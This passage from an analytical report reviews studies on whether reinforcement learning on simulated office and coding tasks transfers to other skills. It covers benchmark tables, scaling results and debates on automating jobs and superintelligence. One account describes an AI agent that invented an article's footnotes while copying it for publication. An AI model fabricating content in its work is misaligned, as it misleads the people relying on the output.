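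A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The software adapter gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness that Surge had also used for training, but only 1.6 in Terminus 2. This gap may not be typical, because a month earlier Surge had obtained a much better result with another model on the same benchmark in Terminus 2. If it were typical, it would be a serious limitation, because the skill would depend on one program's conventions.

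In that study, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. In 1,000 of them the model had to change a real codebase, and in the other 700 it had to produce something at the command line. The reward was the share of the requested checks that the result passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything in the codebase that had previously worked. The scores rose on all six outside benchmarks:

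| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, and SWE-Marathon's large gain is a rise from one success to five on 20 tasks. Pooling the independent sets of tasks gives stronger evidence, with a gain of 7.0 points and an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. Surge collected its training data before four of the benchmarks were released, so it is unlikely that the training tasks were copied from those four.

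Kimi gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the Nemotron software adapter gained 1.6. There are at least two possible explanations for the difference. Kimi's training included 700 command-line tasks, and the Nemotron adapter's included none. Kimi's "before" score also came from another organisation's tests, whereas Surge measured both Nemotron scores itself. Either way, the Kimi study concerns transfer from some coding tasks to others. Its best evidence of transfer to less similar tasks is SWE-Marathon, where a model has to build a whole system over several hours, much longer than any task in Kimi's training.

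### New ability or greater reliability?

Training could raise these scores by teaching a model new abilities or by making it more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. In Mowshowitz's terms, job data would be "extra fuel" for a model's intelligence if it taught new abilities, but only a complement if it just made the model more reliable.

Much of the evidence suggests that training makes a model more reliable. Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code failed 83 of the DeepSWE tasks in Surge's own test, but its median failed attempt still passed 86% of the checks on the feature it was supposed to build. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote nearly everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 checks because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the original model already had most of the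 relevant knowledge, and that training taught it "a way of finishing work". They also cite Yue and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find.

The Corecraft study allows a rough test, because Surge ran Toolathlon three times with each version of GLM 4.6:

| Of 108 Toolathlon tasks | Before | After |
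|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one of three runs | 32 | 38 |
| Solved in all three runs | 10 | 19 |

The second row nearly doubled while the first rose by less than a fifth, which is roughly what we would expect if training had only made the model more reliable. The six extra tasks in the first row could be new abilities, but three runs are too few to tell, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail it three times in a row 73% of the time. The same doubt applies to Terminal-Bench 4, where Kimi went from no successes to five with one attempt at each task. To tell new abilities from greater reliability, researchers would have to give the original model hundreds of attempts at the tasks that only the trained model solved, and none of the four studies did so.

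Small improvements in reliability add up over a long task, so this isn't very reassuring. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the job about 5% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, with no other improvement, it will finish about 37% of the time. Real mistakes are often recoverable, so the effect would usually be smaller. But AI research involves many long tasks, and a model that already has extensive knowledge of machine learning might contribute far more once it stopped dropping requirements halfway through.

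Making a model's ordinary work more consistent won't give it ideas that it would never produce in any number of attempts. So this sort of job training could bring superintelligence considerably closer if getting there mainly requires applying the knowledge models already have, carefully and at length. If it requires ideas that current models can't produce, these experiments give little reason to think that practising office work would help.

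### Evidence from outside Surge AI

The closest independent result is much smaller. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate about 10,300 attempts at software engineering tasks, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. The gain was similar in two harnesses. But programming and command-line work are similar, so this only weakly supports the claim that training on office work improves programming. The researchers did not test whether training on command-line tasks improves software engineering.

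*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examined this more systematically by training a model in one environment at a time and testing it in the others. According to Ritchie and colleagues, training carried over better from environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required longer sequences of actions. How realistic an environment was, or how closely it resembled the test, mattered less. The study covered only four environments. Its researchers deliberately varied only the amount of information, so the finding about length is a correlation.

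It nevertheless raises a problem for Surge's explanation. Mehta and colleagues partly attributed Corecraft's wide benefits to its realism, but did not train a model on a less realistic version for comparison. If length and richness of information matter more than realism, a laboratory might get much of the same improvement from long artificial puzzles that don't resemble any real job. Simulated offices would then be easier to replace as a source of general capability, and the companies that build them would have less influence on when superintelligence arrives. Other independent studies have found weaker transfer than Surge did, and in some cases a model trained on one kind of task became worse at others.

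## When does narrow training fail to carry over?

Reinforcement learning can leave a model worse at subjects outside its training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models before and after this training, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

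Individual models varied widely around these averages. Of the 18 models, six improved outside their training subjects and twelve got worse, with changes ranging from +24 to −28 points. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming but lost 23 elsewhere. Its developers trained a version twice the size by the same method, and it gained about 25 points both in programming and elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subject, so some of the training was probably just poor.

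A few of the losses may have little to do with reasoning. After one model was trained on financial questions, its score fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about a third, so the model was presumably failing, both before and after training, to answer in a form the grader recognised.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse at knowledge questions. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics and got worse at its own subject. The researchers think mathematics and programming share a strict step-by-step structure, whereas legal and medical questions require interpretation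 and vary more among themselves. Such a small model may also contain too little legal or medical knowledge for training to help.

The effect on other subjects also depends on the starting model. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The same training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, the latter small but statistically significant. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects was about five points both times, so the more consistent finding is that most of the benefit stays in the trained subject.

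If the same pattern holds in larger models, training on software would help more with other technical work, including much of AI research, than with law or medicine.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that how well training carries over depends on the field being tested. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose fairly easily after training in other fields. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) rose much less unless the model had trained on that field.

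The researchers suggest that pre-training explains the difference. The original model's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped the model apply that material. The data included far fewer logic puzzles. Even in mathematics, code and science, training in other fields raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

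Harder practice problems made this worse in some cases. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of all difficulties, and then separately on a selection of mainly hard ones:

| Test | All difficulties (%) | Mainly hard (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC, competition mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
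| AIME 2024, harder competition mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval, easy programming | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard programming | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab, easier questions about tables | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt, harder questions about tables | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on the hard problems made the model better at mathematics but worse at beginner-level programming. This could matter for job data, because sellers compete to offer tasks that the best models still fail. A laboratory that bought only those tasks might get less general benefit than one that also included some easier work.

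Much of this is easy to fix by training on more fields. When the researchers trained one model on all six fields together, it did about as well in each field as a model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. A laboratory that finds a skill isn't carrying over can usually just add examples of the missing skill. Weak transfer is therefore less of an obstacle to general AI than it first appears, and laboratories have a reason to buy data about many kinds of work.

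### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

These results bear on the dispute, mentioned with Surge's experiments, about whether reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

Training can make a model more useful while narrowing what it can do. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after training it always solves A and never solves B. Its average pass rate on one attempt rises from 26% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have an 87% chance of solving B at least once, for an average of 93%, while the trained model would still average 50%.

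According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@*k* when *k* was large, and concluded that current methods give a model no fundamentally new reasoning ability. Other experiments also suggest this. They improved models' mathematics by giving random rewards, rewarding wrong answers, or training on a single problem. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. However, these methods work much better on Qwen models than on most others.

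Cheng and colleagues only partly reproduced the finding. On AIME problems, their smaller trained model fell behind the original once each had 64 attempts, but the larger one stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, training expanded the range of puzzles that both sizes could solve. They also noticed that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, so each extra attempt adds less. Sampling with more randomness recovered some of the loss, which suggests that pass@*k* measures variety as well as ability. They cite a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that much longer training produced strategies the original model never found, even in a very large number of attempts.

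The claim that reinforcement learning never teaches anything new therefore looks too strong. But the clearest new ability in these experiments, solving zebra puzzles, appeared in models that had practised zebra puzzles, and improvement spread most easily to subjects the model already knew well. If this is generally true, practising office work will improve a model's other work mainly by drawing out knowledge from pre-training, and laboratories will have to teach unfamiliar skills one at a time.

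### Is a realistic workplace better?

Exam questions are a poor stand-in for jobs, where every action changes the situation. The four environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study mainly by researchers at Meta, require a model to act. In WebShop it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In Sokoban it pushes a box around a grid without getting it stuck. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and SciWorld of similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. These are the success rates of the model, Llama 3.1 8B, with asterisks marking the environment in which it trained:

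| Training | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8* | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2* |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, which is the "tax" of the title. In this study, an environment that "generalises well" is one that lowers scores elsewhere less. Training in SciWorld lowered scores in the other three environments by an average of 2.2 points. The average drop was 3.7 points after training in Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

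Realism doesn't explain this ranking. ALFWorld's household is much more lifelike than Sokoban, a grid puzzle, and its tasks resemble those in SciWorld, yet Sokoban training left the model better at SciWorld than ALFWorld training did (13.0% against 10.0%). This comparison is a little unfair, because the model had learned far more in ALFWorld than in Sokoban. Doubling the length of the Sokoban training raised the model's gain in Sokoban to 68 points, but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld figure. The Sokoban-trained model kept a clear lead on WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%.

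The researchers instead credit richer information and longer tasks. They measured information by the average length of the text describing each situation, which was about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld. To test its effect, they added irrelevant details to half the training attempts, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, so the model had to pick out what mattered. The model trained in WebShop with these details scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without them, and did better than before any training. Average scores outside the training environment rose in all six comparisons, though some individual scores fell.

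The evidence about longer tasks is weaker. The researchers treat these tasks as requiring more complex planning, and measured complexity by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. An environment where the model usually fails will therefore look complex even if the solutions are short. The averages for Sokoban and ALFWorld were also close, at 44 and 42 steps.

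Two training choices made as much difference as the environment. One was whether the model first had a warm-up, in which it learned by imitating examples. The model in the table had a warm-up on ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. This helped it keep the skills the warm-up covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop scores fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with the warm-up and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. But the warm-up made the model more likely to lose other skills. After WebShop training, Sokoban scores fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up and stayed at about 12.5% without it.

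The other choice was whether the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. A model trained in ALFWorld without written reasoning scored 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for one trained with it. Models trained without it sometimes scored as well or better in their own training environment, so a developer who checked only that score would not notice the damage. The researchers think that a model acting without written reasoning learns shortcuts specific to one environment. However, models trained in WebShop without written reasoning did better at Sokoban than those trained with it.

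### What happens as environments multiply?

Training on a single environment is an extreme case, since laboratories buy environments by the hundred. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to expand this kind of training: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks in the same environment, and building environments that follow different rules. They count an environment as new only if it responds differently to what the model does, offers different actions, or gives different information or feedback. An accounting program with a new colour scheme and different invoices would not qualify. They argue that only such changes in the rules teach a model to work out unfamiliar ones, but they do not test this experimentally.

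In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for real data on thousands of subjects and turn it into 1,978 environments with nearly 20,000 software tools. They then trained Qwen3-8B in increasing numbers of these environments. Its average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The score rose most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, then kept improving more slowly.

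Half of the gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The starting score also seems to be the untrained model's, since that model's scores on the four tests average exactly 18.4%. The full training included imitating 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so some of the 20-point gain may come from copying rather than from the variety of environments. Scores kept rising as the number of environments grew from 10 to nearly 2,000, which is better evidence that variety helps.

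Dong and colleagues also reported improvements in mathematics, software engineering and general knowledge. A model from another project, EnvScaler, had trained in a different set of artificial environments and did worse than the original Qwen3-8B at software engineering in the same tests. Training in many environments evidently doesn't guarantee wide transfer.

The most careful comparison of environments, tasks and attempts is *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers varied one of the three at a time and fitted this curve:

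$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_{\infty}$$

*L* is a measure of failure, the negative logarithm of the success rate. *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the failure that would remain however large *D* became. *K* is a constant. The exponent α shows how quickly more data helps. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a programming tool, the results were:

| What increases | Exponent α | Reduction in avoidable failure from doubling it |
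|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of work that He and colleagues tested. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

It helped most to train on separate "worlds", such as different websites or software projects, each with its own contents. In software engineering, the researchers compared training on 64 variants of one project with training on eight variants of each of eight projects. Using eight projects raised success on projects outside the training data from 18.0% to 26.1%, with the same total amount of training. Reworking the tools within one world helped only about as much as adding tasks. Changing only the contents, such as by setting a new problem in the same environment, barely helped.

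This seems to favour companies that simulate many different workplaces, but the advantage depends on what each simulation costs. An automatically generated environment cost about $4.10 and a task $0.18. The researchers estimate that new environments are the best use of money until each costs more than roughly $40, and they suspect that a software project with working tests already exceeds that. A simulated office built by hand must cost far more. Their calculation therefore supports variety, but it doesn't show that expensive, lifelike offices are the best way to get it.

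The experiment also measured transfer within one type of work. The researchers trained some models on software projects and tested them on other software projects, and trained others on websites and tested them on websites. A steep curve in that experiment does not show that practice in accounting offices would make a model better at programming.

### What decides whether job training spreads?

If a laboratory trained a small model for a long time on difficult invoices in one accounting program, with no written reasoning and no other tasks, the model would probably become good at processing invoices but worse at much else. The training would be more likely to help with other tasks if the invoices came from hundreds of differently organised companies, were surrounded by irrelevant records, and were mixed with other kinds of work. It would also help more with tasks that the model already half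 understood from pre-training. For example, learning to check invoices could help a model that knows how to program but forgets to test its work. A model that has never seen a particular engineering program would still need practice with that program.

AI labs can control most of these conditions, so whether job data stays narrow is partly a business decision. A company that wants a cheap, dependable invoice system can train a separate adapter and ignore everything else. Developers of general models have good reason to choose varied data, and they include the largest buyers of RL environments.

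The experiments are less informative about how much those buyers gain. The academic studies used reinforcement learning on models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their findings on the effect of size conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in their training subjects than outside them, and that this gap widened with size. Cheng and colleagues found that their larger model was better at discovering new solutions. He and colleagues found that larger models benefited slightly more from variety, but they tested models only up to 14 billion parameters. Surge found that training on office work improved software engineering in a model with 122 billion parameters, so size might be one reason it found more transfer than most of the academic studies did.

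Experiments that train a model on a single field also overstate the damage a large laboratory would suffer. Its developers can keep training the model on old skills alongside new ones, and can discard a version that has forgotten something important. The losses in the Meta experiment show the risk of careless training, but they are poor evidence that buying job data would slow a laboratory down.

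To estimate *T*, the transfer term in the sum of the five routes, we would need to know how much more simulated offices would improve a large model that has already trained on code, mathematics and thousands of other environments. None of these researchers measured that. The diminishing returns in *Agent-World* suggest that the large model would gain less than small models that started from almost nothing, unless the new offices taught something that its earlier environments didn't.

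## Could AI automate most jobs without becoming generally intelligent?

Even if little of what a model learns in one job carries over to the next, AI companies could teach it every job. The resulting system might do most paid work but still need special training for anything new. In that case, data used to automate accounting would do little to advance other kinds of AI, and automating jobs would be less alarming to people who worry about superintelligence.

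Whether an AI system that could automate most jobs would count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel uses AGI to mean, for example, AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. By that standard, a system that had automated nearly all office work would be generally intelligent, however it had learned the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) more helpfully distinguishes competence, which is what a system can already do, from the capacity to learn. A bright school-leaver is incompetent at most jobs but could learn almost any of them within a few years. AI might instead be competent at most jobs but very slow to learn a new one.

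### One skill at a time

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress people credit to better algorithms came from better data. He thinks few algorithmic changes have had a large effect. The main one was the switch to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and even that depended on having the right tasks. Patel quotes him as saying that benchmark gains reflect "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and model answers.

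Millidge compared this to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thought the need for so much handmade data showed that models still lack whatever lets people learn efficiently, and he moved his forecast for AGI slightly later.

But even if Millidge is right about data, automation could still be rapid. A laboratory could identify a valuable skill that its models lack, buy training data for it, include the data in the next big training run, and then move on to another skill. No step requires the model to learn as efficiently as a person. The cycle could continue until AI did most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so.

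Teaching AI each job separately might be affordable. If there are 1,000 occupations and teaching AI each one costs $1 billion, the total would be $1 trillion, less than 2% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year.

The cost might also fall with each occupation, because models already generalise to some extent and AI can help build the environments. If each occupation cost 1% less to teach than the one before, teaching a thousand would cost about $100 billion in total, and the last would cost only about $44,000. It would be hard to call a system that could learn a new occupation for $44,000 a poor learner. So this procedure could lead to general intelligence if the cost of each new skill keeps falling. If the cost stays at $1 billion per occupation, AI could automate most jobs without getting any better at learning new ones.

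### Skills that nobody can list in advance

Patel doubts that AI laboratories could automate even one whole job by training in a fixed set of skills. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each biology laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks like this one, some of which change from day to day. Employers value people partly because they don't have to build a training programme for each task.

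Whether this prevents automation depends on how many workplaces share a task. Suppose training a model to recognise the cells costs $50,000 and saves a technician two hours a week at $50 an hour. A single laboratory would take almost ten years to recover the cost. If 1,000 laboratories could use the same model, each would pay $50 and recover it within a week. I suspect a lot of office work is closer to the second case, since millions of people use the same spreadsheets and accounting rules. But much of what makes an experienced employee useful is specific to one company, such as knowing which manager must approve what.

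In June 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for producing his show. He concluded, partly from this experience, that it was hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of language models, and that stodgy managers weren't the only reason big companies had been slow to adopt them.

Some skills are also hard to practise in a simulation. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says a task must be both easy to check and "grindable", meaning that a laboratory can run many attempts from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can all try to add the same feature to the same software, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs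 than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

Simulated offices solve the Amazon problem, but they help much less with winning a court case, building a business or getting a candidate elected. These tasks take months or years, involve other people who react, and can't be restarted. Patel estimates that models need about a million times as much data in training as a person does, and there may never be that much data for work like this. The laboratories are betting that enough practice on gradable tasks will produce a general skill at handling unfamiliar ones. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether it will.

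Patel also argues that the laboratories must expect models to remain poor at learning on the job, because they are training models on Excel in advance. That training would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job as people do, and if they aren't, AGI is not close. Some people answer that the training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover a better way to learn. Patel replies that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides.

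I don't find this inference convincing. A lab that expected a breakthrough in two years would still want to sell software to consultants in the meantime. Teaching a model a common skill once is also more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, as Patel accepts for tools such as web browsers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the automated-researcher plan. It accepts that with current methods, automating the whole economy could require millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect, but it expects AI researchers to discover a method that needs no more examples than a person does. A learning method can generalise very well even though the models it trains often don't. For example, a network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either game by training on it.

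If that happens, a better learning algorithm will make most jobs automatable, and simulated offices will have mattered only if they helped to produce that algorithm. They might have helped somewhat. Forethought thinks generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited, so laboratories may have to build training data for most individual AI research tasks too.

Teaching skills one at a time may also become harder above human level. Laboratories can now pay an investment banker to demonstrate financial modelling, or have an AI rebuild software that people have already written. Superintelligence would need better data than human experts could demonstrate. Forethought thinks AI could produce this data, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but expects progress to slow above human level. A laboratory could therefore reach roughly expert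 performance in most jobs and still be far from superintelligence.

### What if AI learns while it works?

Patel's later essay describes how automating jobs could itself make AI more general. He suggests that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. If it got a thumbs up, the developer would train what the AI had learned that week into the underlying model, and every other copy would benefit.

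One method for this is on-policy self-distillation. During the week, the model builds up a long record of the company's files, instructions and corrections, which helps it predict what to do next. The developer trains the model to make the same predictions at each token without the record. This requires no grader for the final result and gives much more detailed feedback than a single score for a whole task, but the model must have learned the right lessons from the record.

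If this works, laboratories will no longer have to list the missing skills in advance. An AI will learn skills close to those it already has, take on slightly different work, and learn from that too. Using AI in more jobs would then directly improve the general model, which would make job automation more likely to hasten superintelligence. But Patel expects progress to be gradual. In December 2025 he thought AI might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

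### Separate services or general agents?

Drexler proposed an earlier version of the idea that AI could do nearly everything without a single general mind. In his "Comprehensive AI Services" model, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded job such as translation. One of these services develops new ones when someone needs a task done that no existing service can do. Agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions to achieve a goal, are one kind of product in the collection, but progress doesn't depend on them.

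Drexler expects the services eventually to reach a superintelligent level across nearly all tasks and to automate AI research along the way. Together, they would meet this report's definition of superintelligence. He argues that such a collection could be easier to control than one powerful agent with its own goals, but warns that the services could also help people build dangerous agents.

Drexler wrote just before large language models became important, and they have changed the economics of specialisation. Suppose training a separate system for each service costs $100 million, while one general model costs $2 billion plus $5 million to adapt it to each service. Separate systems are cheaper for ten services, at $1 billion against $2.05 billion, but for 100 services they cost $10 billion against $2.5 billion. A company that wants to automate many jobs therefore has good reason to build the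 general model first. It can then automate those jobs in quick succession, which could make the lead time quite short.

The essayist Gwern Branwen raises a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI could remain a tool, like a route planner that suggests directions and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern thinks competition will push people to let AI act for itself. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast unless the supervisor is removed. In chess, people working with computers at first chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, the human contribution shrank mostly to preparing openings.

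Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can seek out the experience they need. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games.

This is a good argument that AI products will become more autonomous, and RL environments are sold largely for training agents. It's a weaker argument that they will become general. AlphaGo was an agent that could only play Go, and a company could sell an agent that handled invoices without supervision but had no other skills. So Gwern's argument undermines Karnofsky's proposal more than Drexler's, since Drexler's collection already includes agents.

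### How specialised is ordinary work?

The disagreement about Mechanize was partly about which of these futures it was building. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the company as a push towards specialised AI, a commenter called Siebe replied that it was clearly aiming at general AI that acts independently over long periods. Richard Ngo called its plan "one of the least specialized AI products I've ever heard a company pitch", as Mowshowitz records. Ngo pointed to skills listed in the announcement, including finishing long tasks with no clear criterion of success, coordinating with others, and changing priorities when something goes wrong. He said that calling these skills narrow made the word useless, and that they included the most direct paths to superintelligence. He also expected autonomy to be the last part of AGI to arrive, which would mean Mechanize was working on the part holding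 AGI back.

Ngo seems right about the announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh's hope is more plausible for particular tasks than for whole jobs, as an experiment by a writer at Epoch AI illustrates. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the writer spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from work, trying to get AI to do them:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website** for an economic model with over 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the real model, and it lacked some features.
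- **Writing an article** from data on a forecasting survey. Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small faults that the writer would rather have started again.
- **Publishing a finished article**, which takes a person about two hours of copying and formatting. One agent struggled to copy the text out of Google Docs. Another copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

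The publishing task is fairly narrow. Training a model on a simulated copy of the publishing software would probably teach it to handle footnotes but have little effect on its other abilities. Writing the article is much closer to Ngo's description, since nobody can fully specify what makes it good and the writer has to respond to other people's comments. The same person does both tasks, so a company that taught AI only the narrow parts would automate only some of the job.

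Automating only part of a job could still put many people out of work. The founders of Mechanize told Patel that AI would soon book flights but that this wouldn't matter much to travel agents, who mostly do other things. Mowshowitz replied that if AI does 90% of the work, one person can do what remains of ten people's jobs, and the employer can dismiss the other nine. He also suspected that AI's abilities at different parts of a job are highly correlated, so AI would soon be able to do the remaining parts too. With help from an AI model, he divided a travel agent's work into six parts, and thought AI could already do most of them or would soon be able to. He expected the last part, negotiating with people who may refuse to deal with AI, to be harder, but probably not very hard except at the very top of the market.

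The Epoch writer is more cautious, and thinks that listing a job's tasks and predicting when AI will do each one gives dates that are too early. People often don't notice an obstacle until AI has removed the ones before it. For example, once AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part is asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

### Do AI's skills improve together?

If Mowshowitz is right about correlation, a model's scores on very different tests should rise and fall together. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation across the scores. Researchers first used the idea for human intelligence tests, where people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at puzzles.

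A general factor in AI scores is harder to interpret. If three successive models score 20%, 40% and 60% on coding and 30%, 50% and 70% on accounting, the scores on the two subjects are perfectly correlated. This could be because each model was more intelligent than the last, or because the developer bought more coding and accounting data every year. Training a model on one kind of work and testing it on another, as Surge AI and others did, provides better evidence because the researchers know what data they added.

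A pattern reported by Epoch AI fits both explanations. METR measures an AI's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. For tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, which come largely from software tasks. If the main figure were five hours, the horizon for computer use could be as short as three minutes. But both were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year, so computer use stayed about three years behind software.

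A gap that large means no single level of ability applied to everything. The similar growth rates suggest that a common cause was improving both, but laboratories were working hard on both, so we can't tell from this whether one would have improved without the other.

Money may explain part of the unevenness. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay around $70,000. Total pay is therefore roughly nine times as large in software, so a laboratory choosing which skill to invest in next would probably choose software. Code is also easier to grade than prose. We would expect software to come first if laboratories were adding valuable skills one at a time, though it might also have come first because pre-training data contains so much code.

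High scores on work benchmarks don't settle the question either. OpenAI's GDPval consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped prepare. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on it, yet Epoch AI described AI's economic effects as still muted. Epoch's explanation is that benchmarks need tidy, self-contained tasks, while real work often involves missing context and unclear instructions. Patel similarly says that models have become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later.

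Both remarks predate the latest models, and the Epoch writer expected rapid improvement. The writer gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of completing each of the three tasks satisfactorily by the end of 2026. But the writer gave it an even chance of rebuilding the website by about late 2027, publishing the article by mid-2028, and writing one by late 2028 or early 2029.

### Specialised products built on general models

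Developers now make specialised AI by training a general model further, as the company Paper Instruments did with Ultramarine 1 Flash, released in October 2026. It took GLM-5.3 Flash, an openly available general model, and gave it reinforcement learning on tasks from finance, law, consulting and operations. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that this raised scores on all six office-work benchmarks it tried, by an average of 4.1 points, and that the model produced 6.5% fewer tokens.

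The company also compared Ultramarine with four general models on its own set of office tasks:

| Model | Cost per task | Score compared with Ultramarine |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramarine 1 Flash | $0.13 | |
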